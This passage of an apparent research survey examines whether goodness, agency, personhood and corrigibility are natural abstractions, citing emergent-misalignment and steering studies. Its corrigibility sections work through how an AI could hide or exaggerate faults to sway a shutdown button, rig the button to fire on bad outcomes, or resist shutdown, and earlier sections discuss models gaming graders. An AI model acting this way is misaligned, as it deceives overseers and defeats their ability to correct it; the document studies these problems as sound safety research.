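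The effect also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question. The model's activations for each question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. The researchers also fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum. Both the lowest-rated and the highest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, though the highest-rated caused less. Training on good chemistry answers should not lead a model to adopt a concept of bad conduct, so part of the effect may be that any further training erodes what a model learned in its safety training.

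*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied one model, shows that a change that looks moral can depend on something as superficial as the length of an answer. A model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice recovered after about 40 examples of safe advice, and then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. One might expect such a quick recovery if a single direction controlled good behaviour. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

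### Whether one direction makes a concept simple

Even if every model had one clear direction for good and bad, goodness might not have a short description. A model can also have a single direction for "elephant", and that doesn't make elephants simple. The direction represents how strongly a passage involves elephants. Most of what the model has learned about them, such as their size, their trunks and how their herds behave, is in the rest of the network, which computes that strength from the text and then uses it.

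A direction takes far less space to write down than the model it comes from. In Reblitz-Richardson's main model, a direction is a list of 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each takes up 32,768 bits, or about 4 kilobytes. The model's 1.5 billion parameters take up 24 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes, at the same precision. Someone who has the model can specify the concept in 4 kilobytes, but those 4 kilobytes are meaningless without the model. In the notation used earlier for cruelty, K(goodness | model) is small, but K(goodness) could still be very large.

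An optimist can reply that designers do have the model, so they only need to point to the part of the network that represents elephants, rather than describe an elephant from scratch. The same would be true of goodness. Human values could then be as complex as Yudkowsky says, but their complexity would matter much less in practice. This reply is sound but limited, and it is close to Kosoy's point about labelled data.

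But designers must then find the right direction, and a few examples don't determine it. Reblitz-Richardson's probes had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so many directions would have separated the sentences perfectly. Two standard methods for choosing one gave directions about 45 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.7). Either direction works for classifying ordinary sentences. But if a system went as far as it could along one of them, its movement would be split about equally between what the other method counts as moral and what it doesn't. If *Value is Fragile* is right about how much damage a single omission can do, even a much smaller angle could be disastrous.

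The direction behind emergent misalignment may not run between good and bad. Soligo and colleagues describe the misaligned answers as stereotypically evil, and human writing contains many villains, so a model could have an efficient representation of a villain. The opposite of a villain might be a polite and inoffensive assistant, which falls short of being good.

### What shared data can explain

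Models might agree about morality because morality has a natural structure, or because they were all trained on the same authors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) discusses this problem for concepts in general and reviews evidence that systems trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings organize what they learn in similar ways. In one study, researchers matched a vision model to a language model without paired examples and sorted pictures into ten categories with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In another, brain activity in people looking at pictures of objects correlated with recordings from macaque brains.

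Ramidi and Scharp accept that the similarity is real but deny that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. They point out that all the data comes from human activity under conditions found on Earth. The similarity might also come from the algorithms or from the way human brains process information.

The algorithm is the easiest of these explanations to test for moral concepts. In Reblitz-Richardson's main model, the six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 before training, when the network's parameters were still random, and 0.34 after 5,000 training steps. The common component therefore came from the text, not from the design of the network or the probe.

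It is harder to rule out that the models agree because they all learned from human writing. All 14 of Yu and colleagues' models would have learned the concept of cruelty even if it were only a convention of that writing. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about whether cruelty is a natural abstraction.

Learners have more sources of evidence about physical objects than about moral concepts. A camera records a truck whether or not anyone has written about trucks, and macaques see many of the same things that people do. Ramidi and Scharp also describe a study in which the chemical structure of molecules predicted the words people use for their smells. No instrument records cruelty in this way. A camera can film one person hurting another, but people still have to label the act "cruel".

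The studies show that a network with no body and no childhood can learn to apply moral words to new cases, which some readers of McDowell might have doubted. We would expect this result if moral concepts are like the shape of the human body, which any learner that deals with humans would have to represent, but it gives almost no support to the idea that they are like the sphere.

### Representing a value and acting on it

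Emergent misalignment also illustrates the difference between having a concept and being motivated by it. If Soligo and colleagues are right, the model already had a concept of bad conduct before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed how much that concept influenced its answers. A researcher who found the concept before fine-tuning would have learned little about how the model would behave afterward.

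Han and colleagues come closest to measuring the difference. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they extracted one direction from answers the model gave without special instructions and another from answers it gave when instructed to prioritize that value. Steering along either direction raised the model's score for the value on a six-point questionnaire. They then removed each direction's overlap with the other and steered again.

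| Source of the direction | Average rise in score | Rise after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| Instruction to prioritize the value | 2.21 | 1.62 |

The instructed and uninstructed directions overlap, and the shared part seems to carry the meaning of the value. But the instructed direction keeps most of its effect when the shared part is removed. The rest of the instructed direction was similar for all ten values, and steering along it made the model better at following some instructions unrelated to values, such as a request to use a particular grammatical gender in a translation. A model can therefore express benevolence partly through a general tendency to follow instructions. A good score on a questionnaire doesn't show whether the model is relying on the value's meaning or on this tendency, and even the uninstructed direction only shows what a model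 tends to write.

Tests based on moral dilemmas have a similar limitation. A system may answer trolley problems well because it has learned what thoughtful people write about them. Its answers don't show what it would do if it could act on a large scale and search for outcomes that nobody has written about. Steering experiments give a small hint of what happens when a model is pushed hard toward a value. Han and colleagues found that stronger steering kept raising the scores for a value while the model's general knowledge got worse, so they stopped at a moderate strength. *BACH-V* also reports that overly strong steering fails. A direction that works well within the normal range of a model's activations may represent something else, or nothing, far outside that range.

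One reason for optimism is that models form human-like moral concepts while learning to predict text, before developers train them to act as assistants. The later training has to work with these existing concepts. If it rewards honest and considerate answers, the easiest change may be to give the model's concepts of honesty and consideration more influence over its behaviour. Emergent misalignment is evidence that training can work like this, since a model trained on one kind of harm seems to draw on a broad concept it already had. The same mechanism could also spread good behaviour, but none of these experiments tested whether good behaviour gained in this way would last as a system became more capable.

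A model trained on graded answers could also come to aim at whatever the grader rewards instead of at goodness, which is Wentworth's worry about data that is too good. Suppose graders reward the honest answer 95% of the time and a flattering one the other 5%. Over 1,000 graded answers, a system that aims at honesty will miss about 50 rewards that a system aiming at the grader's approval will get. With little training, the model may learn to aim at honesty because it already has a prominent concept of it. Longer training increasingly favours aiming at approval, because the missed rewards add up. Ordinary questions won't reveal which aim a system has acquired, because the honest answer is usually also the one graders reward.

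Aiming at reward may also affect how a model behaves outside graded tasks. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their grading, even on harmless tasks, became misaligned more broadly. In human writing, people who cheat on tests tend to have other faults, and the models may have learned that pattern.

### Training without human moral language

A model trained without any human writing could help separate natural structure from shared text. Researchers might train one on silent footage of people's daily lives, preferably from fixed cameras, because people point handheld cameras at what they find important. They could then give it a few clips that people had labelled as cruelty or accidental harm and test how well it sorted the rest. As a control, they could train a second model of the same size on footage of weather and traffic. If the first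 model needed 20 labelled clips to sort the rest well and the second needed thousands, something close to the concept of cruelty would have to be present in human behaviour, apart from what people write about it.

That would still only show that cruelty is like the human shape. To test whether any moral concept is like the sphere, the training data would have to leave out humans too. It could be records of animal groups, or of simulated agents that had learned to trade and compete without any human text. Fairness and keeping agreements would be better candidates than cruelty, since game theory gives reasons to expect them among many kinds of agents. If such a model could learn the human concept of a broken agreement from a few examples, shared text could not be the explanation. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have had too little data, or the agents might have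 been too simple to make agreements.

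## Whether agency, preference and personhood are natural abstractions

In records of simulated traders, a programmer has already separated the agents from their surroundings. Nobody does this for ordinary footage, so a model trained on it would have to work out which things in a scene want something, what they want, and which of them can be wronged. If "agent", "preference" and "person" aren't natural abstractions, an AI system could understand fairness and cruelty well and still apply those concepts to the wrong things.

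### Predicting behaviour from goals

Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term, thought the stance is justified when it predicts the system's behaviour well with reasonable effort. If you throw a brick at a man, you can predict that he will duck, because he can see it and doesn't want to get hurt. Predicting the same movement from the light entering his eyes and the chemistry of his nerves would be practically impossible.

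*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares goals with patterns in a picture. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits if the sender lists every dot. But if the dots form regular stripes with nine mistakes, the sender can describe the stripes briefly and give the position of each mistake in about ten bits, which takes little more than 90 bits in total. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

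His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, but one who realized that it was playing chess could just look for a good move. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage it, but it takes far less work.

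Being real in this sense is a weaker condition than being a natural abstraction. Dennett notes that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss, and it must also be possible for people to notice patterns that those creatures miss. But goals are still good candidates for natural abstractions, because any learner that can't compute the physics of a chess player, a dog or a person has the same reason to look for their goals.

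### What an agent would do if its actions had other effects

A short description of past behaviour can make something look like an agent when it isn't one. If a rock happens to fit a pipe exactly, "it minimizes the flow of water" accurately describes its effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes the rock, which would stay as it is if the pipe were wider, whereas a plumber would fetch a bigger plug.

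They illustrate this with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips the opposite way from the one it chose with probability 0.25. Going right therefore gets it the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. If researchers now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

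A thermostat fails the test. Suppose it switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20°C, and someone replaces the heater with a cooler. At 18°C the thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it running as the room gets colder, whereas a person would switch it off. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way round, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way, because these systems usually can't adapt once training stops, but retraining would have produced different behaviour. Many current language models would probably pass without retraining, since they can alter their plans when their instructions mention such a change.

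The verdict also depends on which variables the observer includes. An observer who left the cheese out of the model would conclude that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square, and would discover the mistake once someone moved the cheese.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making several choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. For a thermostat, the choices might be these:

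| Condition | What the observer has to decide |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Is the heater part of the thermostat? |
| Source of action | Does the thermostat cause the switching, or does the person who set the dial? |
| Goal | Does "keep the room at 20°C" count as a goal, or is it just a description? |
| Adaptation | Is switching on and off a change in behaviour, or one fixed rule? |

Abel and colleagues regard the choices as arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

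A concept can depend on a frame and still be natural. Speed is as natural a concept as any in physics, yet a passenger on a train may be moving at 200 km/h relative to the track and not at all relative to her seat. The tests for a natural latent also depend on how an observer divides the world into parts. However, physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues offer nothing similar for agency, and they leave even a precise definition of a frame to later work.

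Naturalness depends on whether different learners would choose similar frames. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose frames by how well they predict, as Dennett's view implies. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of that view, likewise says that there is no observer-independent fact about agency, but that there is an objective fact about how well the stance works for a given observer. Choosing by prediction would exclude many frames, such as one that describes a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock, because this predicts nothing new. An observer could recover the thermostat's 20°C setting from the records of almost any winter week, whether or not they count the heater as part of the device. In such cases the frame only adds a parameter to the concept. Frame-dependence is a bigger problem for naturalness where several frames predict equally well,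 as they may when someone asks whether a company or its managers made a decision.

### Bacteria that seem to want sugar

Biologists use the language of agency even for the bacterium *E. coli*. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes how it finds sugar. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. The cell also adjusts to any constant level of sugar, so the number of phosphates shows whether the concentration is rising or falling. The bacterium keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it is falling. As a result, bacteria in a tray of water soon gather around a sugar cube.

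Biologists say that the bacterium gathers information and acts on it to get food, but their equations contain only chemical concentrations and feedback loops. Wentworth wants a method for deriving the bacterium's goal from these equations, and doesn't think one exists yet. Biologists find it useful to think of the bacterium as having a goal, and he takes this as a sign that the idea has some mathematical structure behind it. That is reasonable evidence, but the idea could also reflect a human tendency to see intentions where there are none, as people do with storms and printers.

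The bacterium probably resembles the thermostat under Kenton and colleagues' definition. A single cell would presumably swim towards a poison that triggered the same sensor as sugar, though natural selection might eventually give its descendants a different sensor. The definition therefore conflicts with the biologists' intuition about the cell but matches their intuition about the lineage.

Wentworth says that "agency" names a cluster of concepts, including optimization, intelligence and having a model of the world, and that researchers will have to work them out at the same time, as Newton did with force and mass. Some uses of the word may not belong in the cluster. *Agency in Physics* (2020) defines the agent as the system whose physical links an account ignores, so the agent could be the wind compressing a gas or a person pushing a piston. The core idea of something that changes its means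 to reach the same end is a good candidate for a natural abstraction like the sphere, but the borderline cases give no reason to expect agreement on exactly where agency starts.

### When a preference says something

A system can behave like an agent without having one consistent set of preferences. Economists often represent preferences by a utility function, which scores every outcome. Traders can sometimes exploit someone whose choices don't fit any such function, like the student who preferred the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, but Wentworth found that a market need not have a utility function, because the trades it will accept depend on how it reached its present state.

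A simple example shows why. A market consists of two traders who together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple, and Bob keeps one quarter of his. If they are equally rich, half of all their wealth is in Apple, so one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left Ann with five sixths of the wealth, the fraction in Apple is

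5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3,

and one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, but it values them differently, so no utility function of those holdings fits its behaviour. An observer can still predict the price by keeping track of Ann and Bob separately. If a person's drives are like traders whose influence rises and falls, as shard theory suggests, the same could be true of her.

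The opposite problem is that preferences are too easy to find. An observer could explain why a rock stays on a hillside by saying that it wants to stay there, that it wants to reach the sea but can't move, or that it wants to climb the hill but chooses its actions badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour alone can't rule out any set of preferences if the observer is free to choose which errors the person makes. The same is true if the observer is free to choose the constraints.

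A preference is informative only if assuming it shortens the description of behavior by more bits than it takes to state, and if other evidence fixes the errors and constraints. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin each day to decide which of two bowls to put food in, and a dog picks the right bowl on 95 days out of 100. A plain record of her choices takes 100 bits. Someone who knows where the food was and assumes that she wants it needs only about 26 bits to specify the five days she got it wrong, plus a few to state the assumption. Saying that she wanted whichever bowl she chose saves nothing, because listing those wants also takes 100 bits. Nor does it help to say that a rock wants to stay put, because gravity and friction already predict that it will.

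Saving bits still doesn't rule out the theory that the dog hates food and keeps failing to avoid it. The observer can rule it out by requiring that a system get more of what it wants when it has more skill, information or freedom. If the dog chooses the food on 99 days once it smells stronger, she wants the food. If a prisoner walks out when a guard unlocks the door, he wasn't staying by choice. This requirement is partly a decision about what "want" means, but it is short and applies to every system alike. But a woman who orders fruit in advance and cake at the counter might eat more cake if she had more money and free time, and people would still disagree about whether she wanted it.

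Two different accounts of what a person wants can predict her behaviour equally well. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who explain the behaviour of a woman called Ella by somewhat different beliefs and desires. Suppose each makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about her. They agree on 900, of which about 850 are right, and each is right about 50 of the 100 on which they disagree, so both are about 90% accurate. If there is no pattern to which of them is right when they disagree, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which account describes what Ella really wants, even if they disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself.

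An observer who knew both accounts could trust the predictions they share, which are right 94% of the time, and treat the others as no better than chance. The overlap between the accounts is therefore a better candidate for a natural abstraction than either account as a whole. This makes simple, well-tested preferences, such as a dog's liking for food, about as natural as agency. A complete ranking of everything a person might want is much less likely to be natural, and in some cases it may not exist.

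### Who people think has a mind

"Person" can mean a being with a certain kind of mind, a being that others can wrong or blame, or a holder of legal rights and duties. These psychological, moral and legal concepts often apply to different things. A newborn has legal rights, and others can wrong her, but she can't plan or deserve blame. A company can own property and sue, but it doesn't feel pain.

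Psychologists have studied the first concept by asking people what has a mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, used an online survey to compare 13 characters in pairs. They included a fetus, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a robot and God. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or planning, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 capacities. The ratings of these capacities varied mainly along two dimensions:

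- Experience, which includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, accounted for 88% of the variation.
- Agency, which includes self-control, memory, planning and morality, accounted for 8%.

Respondents gave God a great deal of agency but little experience. How much they thought a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. How painful they would find it to harm the character correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. People therefore seem to link blame to agency and protection to experience. Harvard's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) interprets the middling experience scores of the fetus and the man in a vegetative state as a sign that people disagree about them.

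Later studies found different numbers of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that Gray and colleagues had learned how people think beings differ from one another, which may not be how people divide up mental life. They asked people about 40 capacities and found that the capacities fell into three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate at least 40 entities, from rocks and viruses to whales and adults, on a handful of capacities. A single dimension explained 80% to 85% of the variation in their four studies.

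These results may be compatible. Rocks have no mental capacities and adults have nearly all of them, so a study that compares very different things will find one strong scale from no mind to a full one. Finer divisions appear when researchers ask which capacities go together. Any search for natural categories that looks for the main ways in which data vary has the same limitation, because its results depend on what the researcher included.

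Weisman and others later questioned 711 adults and 693 children in China, Ghana, Thailand, the United States and Vanuatu. In all five countries, people grouped cognitive abilities, such as remembering, separately from bodily sensations, such as hunger. The countries differed on emotions and social feelings. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a third group in China, Thailand and the United States, but as divided between body and mind in Ghana and Vanuatu.

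Neldner and colleagues interviewed 1,025 children and 190 adults in 33 communities. People generally said that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every country they tended to deny that animals think as humans do. Their answers varied more on whether animals have humanlike feelings. Views of gods also vary. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* suggests that the idea of God as a mind without hunger or pain, common in Abrahamic religions, may be much rarer elsewhere.

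The distinction between thinking and bodily feeling is therefore a plausible natural abstraction, at least for human observers. But it doesn't determine who counts as a person. Neldner and colleagues note that many forager societies regard some animals as persons, and that people who eat meat are more likely to deny complex minds to cows and pigs. The second finding suggests that people sometimes decide how to treat an animal and then adjust their view of its mind.

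### Discovering persons or appointing them

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society finds it useful to give to something. Societies can divide the bundle in different ways, and several authorities can assign different bundles at the same time. An AI system that ran a business might be allowed to own property and be held liable for debts without having a right to vote or not to be switched off. Leibo and colleagues expect people to argue over these assignments and power to influence the result.

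A country's rules about legal personhood, which determine who can own things and sign contracts, are a natural latent for that society, as its other laws are. The idea of a party that others can hold to an agreement may be more widespread, because anyone who makes agreements needs to know whom to blame if one fails. But this need doesn't determine which rights the party should have in return.

The bundle view has a serious problem as an account of moral personhood. Some societies have found it useful to deny slaves almost every right. Most people think those societies were wrong about the slaves, not just that later societies chose a different bundle. This mistake is easy to explain if moral status depends on a real property, such as sentience (the capacity for feelings like pain and pleasure), because the slaves could suffer whatever their legal status.

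Sentience might be a natural abstraction among animals. An injured dog whimpers, guards its leg, avoids the place where it got hurt, and behaves more normally after a painkiller. An observer can infer pain from several of these signs separately, much as the redundancy test requires. A language model can describe pain fluently because it learned from people who feel pain, but it has no body to injure, so the signs don't occur together as they do in a dog. The concept of sentience may therefore work well for animals but give no clear answer about AI systems, even if there is a fact about whether they feel anything. Not everyone accepts that sentience is what matters, and copied or merged minds would also make it unclear how many persons to count.

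In January 2026, Anthropic published a document describing the values it wants its model Claude to have. In it, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. In September, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, attacked this position in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He asserts that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer, and argues that training a powerful system to think it may be conscious will lead it to act as if it has rights, which could make it impossible to control. In December, EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported that he would oppose any similar measures at Microsoft.

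Suleyman's two arguments are independent. Training Claude to expect rights could make it dangerous even if it had feelings, and that danger is not evidence that it lacks them. People can already see that current models plan, remember and communicate, so the dispute is mostly about what Gray and colleagues call experience. On the bundle view, the companies could agree on how to train and treat Claude without settling whether it has experiences. But if moral status depends on sentience and Claude is sentient, the companies could be wronging it even if they agreed on every detail.

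## Whether corrigibility is a simple concept, a natural disposition, or neither

Suleyman's warning that Claude could become impossible to control is a worry that it would stop being corrigible and resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Corrigibility could be "natural" in two senses: the concept could have a short description that many kinds of mind would arrive at, or systems that are good at reaching goals could tend to become corrigible. Either can be true without the other. For example, "Never write the digit seven" is a very short rule, but anyone who does much arithmetic will keep finding reasons to break it.

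### Why an agent might resist the off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. They then studied one small part of this, a button that should shut the system down. They looked for a utility function that would give the system reason to

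- shut down when someone presses the button;
- avoid preventing anyone from pressing it;
- avoid pressing it or causing someone else to press it;
- build other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands;
- pursue its normal goal otherwise.

Suppose a system that runs a warehouse gets 10 points if it keeps running and c points if it shuts down after someone presses the button. It has developed a fault, and there is a 40% chance that the programmers will press the button. The system could hide the fault, which cuts that chance to 10%, or exaggerate it, which raises the chance to 90%. Either trick takes effort, which reduces the points for running to 9.

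| Action | Expected score | c = 0 | c = 9 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4c | 6 | 9.6 | 14 |
| Hide the fault | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c | 8.1 | 9 | 10.1 |
| Exaggerate the fault | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c | 0.9 | 9 | 18.9 |

The system behaves well only if c is between 7 and 10.2. If the tricks took less effort, the range would shrink towards exactly 10. The right value also changes over time. If a large order makes running worth 30 points, a system with c = 10 will start hiding its faults.

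Soares and colleagues examined a technique from Stuart Armstrong that adjusts c automatically. After a press, the system gets the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so it won't use resources to change the chance of a press. But it can still gain by making presses coincide with bad outcomes. Suppose the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an expected score of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score *given no press* is 10, and the system gets 10 points however the coin lands. A system that couldn't reach the button might do something alarming after every setback so that people would press it. Under this technique, a system also wouldn't use any resources to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

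Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five requirements across a broad class of environments. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that safety comes before the system's task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement against causing shutdown, because people may want a system to ask for shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Some frontier models have resisted shutdown in experiments, including experiments in a 2026 paper that *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites, but researchers disagree about whether this shows a drive to keep going or confusion about instructions.

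### A simple core that planning works against

Yudkowsky thinks that the concept of corrigibility is probably simple but that the disposition is not natural. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on Arbital, which Yudkowsky largely wrote, describes an AI that shares its programmers' view that it is unfinished and perhaps flawed in ways it can't detect. The AI welcomes their attempts to fix it. This description doesn't mention anything that humans in particular value. Aliens building an AI would want the same of it, and so would an AI building another AI. If this is right, the concept of corrigibility is no more specific to humans than the concept of a sphere, whereas human values are at best like the shape of the human body.

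Making an AI uncertain about its goal isn't enough to produce this attitude. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that wants to maximize people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. When people object to the opiates, it may switch to stimulants, but it will still resist attempts to turn it off. According to Arbital, a very capable AI that needed to know its programmers' wishes might take them apart to study them, then carry on without them. Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to consult people only until it has learned what it can from them, but corrigibility requires it to accept correction even after that.

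Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case that corrigibility is an anti-natural disposition in the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, they ask readers to imagine a pill that would make them want to commit murder. Most people would refuse it, even if they were sure to enjoy the murders afterwards, because they don't now want anyone to be murdered. Similarly, an AI will judge a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has.

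Yudkowsky and Soares's other main argument is that a system that solves hard problems has to look for ways around obstacles, including a programmer's restrictions. The thinking that finds a clever solution to a technical problem can also find a way around a restriction. They conclude that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably damage one quality or the other. They also expect training to instil some proxy for corrigibility that looks right in tests and goes wrong in a more capable system.

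Yudkowsky has made a similar point about people. Someone might grow up with great respect for an alien that eats babies, but she would want to defer to it less as she thought through her own values more carefully.

Readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a post that reprints the book's arguments, objected that the mathematical models assume an agent with a fixed utility function. If no real agent has one, the difficulty of corrigibility may come from the assumption. Animals, people and governments all depart from it, and people revise what they want as well as what they believe. A defender compared the theory to Newton's theory of gravity, which is imperfect but still makes predictions worth taking seriously. Another reader replied that nobody has a rule for when the utility-function model fails, as physicists do for Newton's theory.

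That reply seems right, and it weakens the conclusions drawn from the shutdown models. It weakens the argument about obstacles less, because that argument depends only on a system persistently looking for ways to finish its task.

### Systems that help to correct themselves

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is more optimistic. In *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay with the same title as the 2015 paper, he argues that designers don't have to get a system exactly right, because a roughly corrigible one will help them improve it. The system he has in mind acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Overseers want their systems to avoid lying and to turn off when told, so the system would do both without designers having to balance its rewards carefully. It wouldn't need a very accurate model of the overseer either, since predicting that she would object to a deception is easier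 than devising one.

Even if the system misunderstood some of her preferences, it would know that she wanted it to understand them better, so it would try to build successors that did. Christiano thinks corrigibility has a basin of attraction, like the one a commenter thought niceness might have.

Suppose each new version of a system gets another 2% of its overseer's preferences wrong through imperfect copying. If nobody corrects these errors, they add up to 40% after 20 versions. But if the overseer fixes half of the inherited errors each time, the total never rises above 4%, because at that level the overseer removes 2% and copying adds 2%.

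This works only if the errors don't affect the system's willingness to accept correction. In one story from the debate, an AI resolves to help its supervisor with everything unless the supervisor someday tries to hurt a certain other person. Although the exception will probably never apply, the AI now has a commitment that its supervisor can't override. Christiano accepts that some small changes would take a system out of the basin, and that his account is informal. He also warns that a system that permits correction only to serve its own long-term values will start to resist if those values differ even slightly from the overseer's.

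Christiano and Yudkowsky have similar intuitions about how simple corrigibility is, but they disagree about what designers can do with it. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of a clean concept of corrigibility that researchers can state in advance and use to analyse AI systems. He doesn't think they need one to build a corrigible system, which could learn corrigible reasoning from people who supervise its steps. The objection on Arbital is that nobody could test a learned principle thoroughly enough to trust it in a much more intelligent system. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, so the system wouldn't treat it as a principle to reconsider.

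### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that systems trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences will automatically become corrigible. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility a system's only goal, so that it aims only to keep certain people, its principals, able to correct it. The system would then have no competing goal, such as curing cancer, that shutdown would prevent it from pursuing.

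Harms thinks that the usual list of desirable properties follows from this one aim. For example, an AI called Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room. Its principal can relight the candle but can't get burned wax back, so Cora blows it out and tells him. When he asks for drawings of cats, Cora draws some but doesn't build a factory to produce more, because a factory would be hard to undo. Obedience follows too, since an instruction is one way for a principal to correct what an AI is doing.

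Another of Harms's examples shows how corrigibility differs from sharing someone's values. Alice often eats ice cream when she is sad. One sad day, she sends her AI agent to buy groceries. Ice cream isn't on the list, but a sale leaves the agent with money to spare. An agent that shared Alice's values would buy ice cream, but a corrigible one would not.

In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Harms said that essentially nobody had tested the proposal empirically. A month later he described several serious flaws in his work, though he still thought corrigibility was the right target.

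One flaw was in his mathematical definition of a person's power, which the AI was supposed to maximize. Let v′ be a person's real values and v a set of values used to judge the outcome. Her power is

v(outcome if she acts on v) − v(outcome if she acts on v′),

averaged over many possible v and v′. Suppose she really wants a garden, and v ranks a pool at 10, a garden at 0 and a wasteland at −100. An obedient AI builds whichever she asks for, which gives 10 − 0 = 10. Another AI builds the pool if she asks for a pool, but creates a wasteland if she asks for the garden she really wants. This gives 10 − (−100) = 110. When v and v′ are the same, the terms cancel, so the wasteland never lowers the AI's score. An AI that maximized this formula would therefore ruin the world for people who ask for what they want, as people usually do.

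The formula had been public for more than a year, and Harms says none of the researchers who read it seemed to notice the problem, though not many had checked the mathematics. The mistake doesn't refute Harms's view that corrigibility is simple, because a simple concept can be hard to formalize. But it makes that intuition less useful to a designer who has to define corrigibility formally.

Harms's other doubts concern the basin of attraction. Two systems can behave almost equally corrigibly but have very different internal designs, so the last step to full corrigibility might require an almost entirely new system. Developers may also stop finding faults long before they have fixed them all. An engineer who repairs a grinding engine can run it to check the repair, but a similar test of a very powerful AI could end in catastrophe. Harms now thinks developers would need a good theory of how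 minds work to know what to look for.

### Whether subgoals already defer to one another

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that goal-directed reasoning could produce deference. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), they imagine a cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. She won't mind if the oven melts afterwards. But if she has to get cocoa powder first, she will try not to melt the oven or break the eggs in the process, because she still needs them. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, meaning she pursues it only for the sake of the cake, so it comes with limits that protect her other subgoals.

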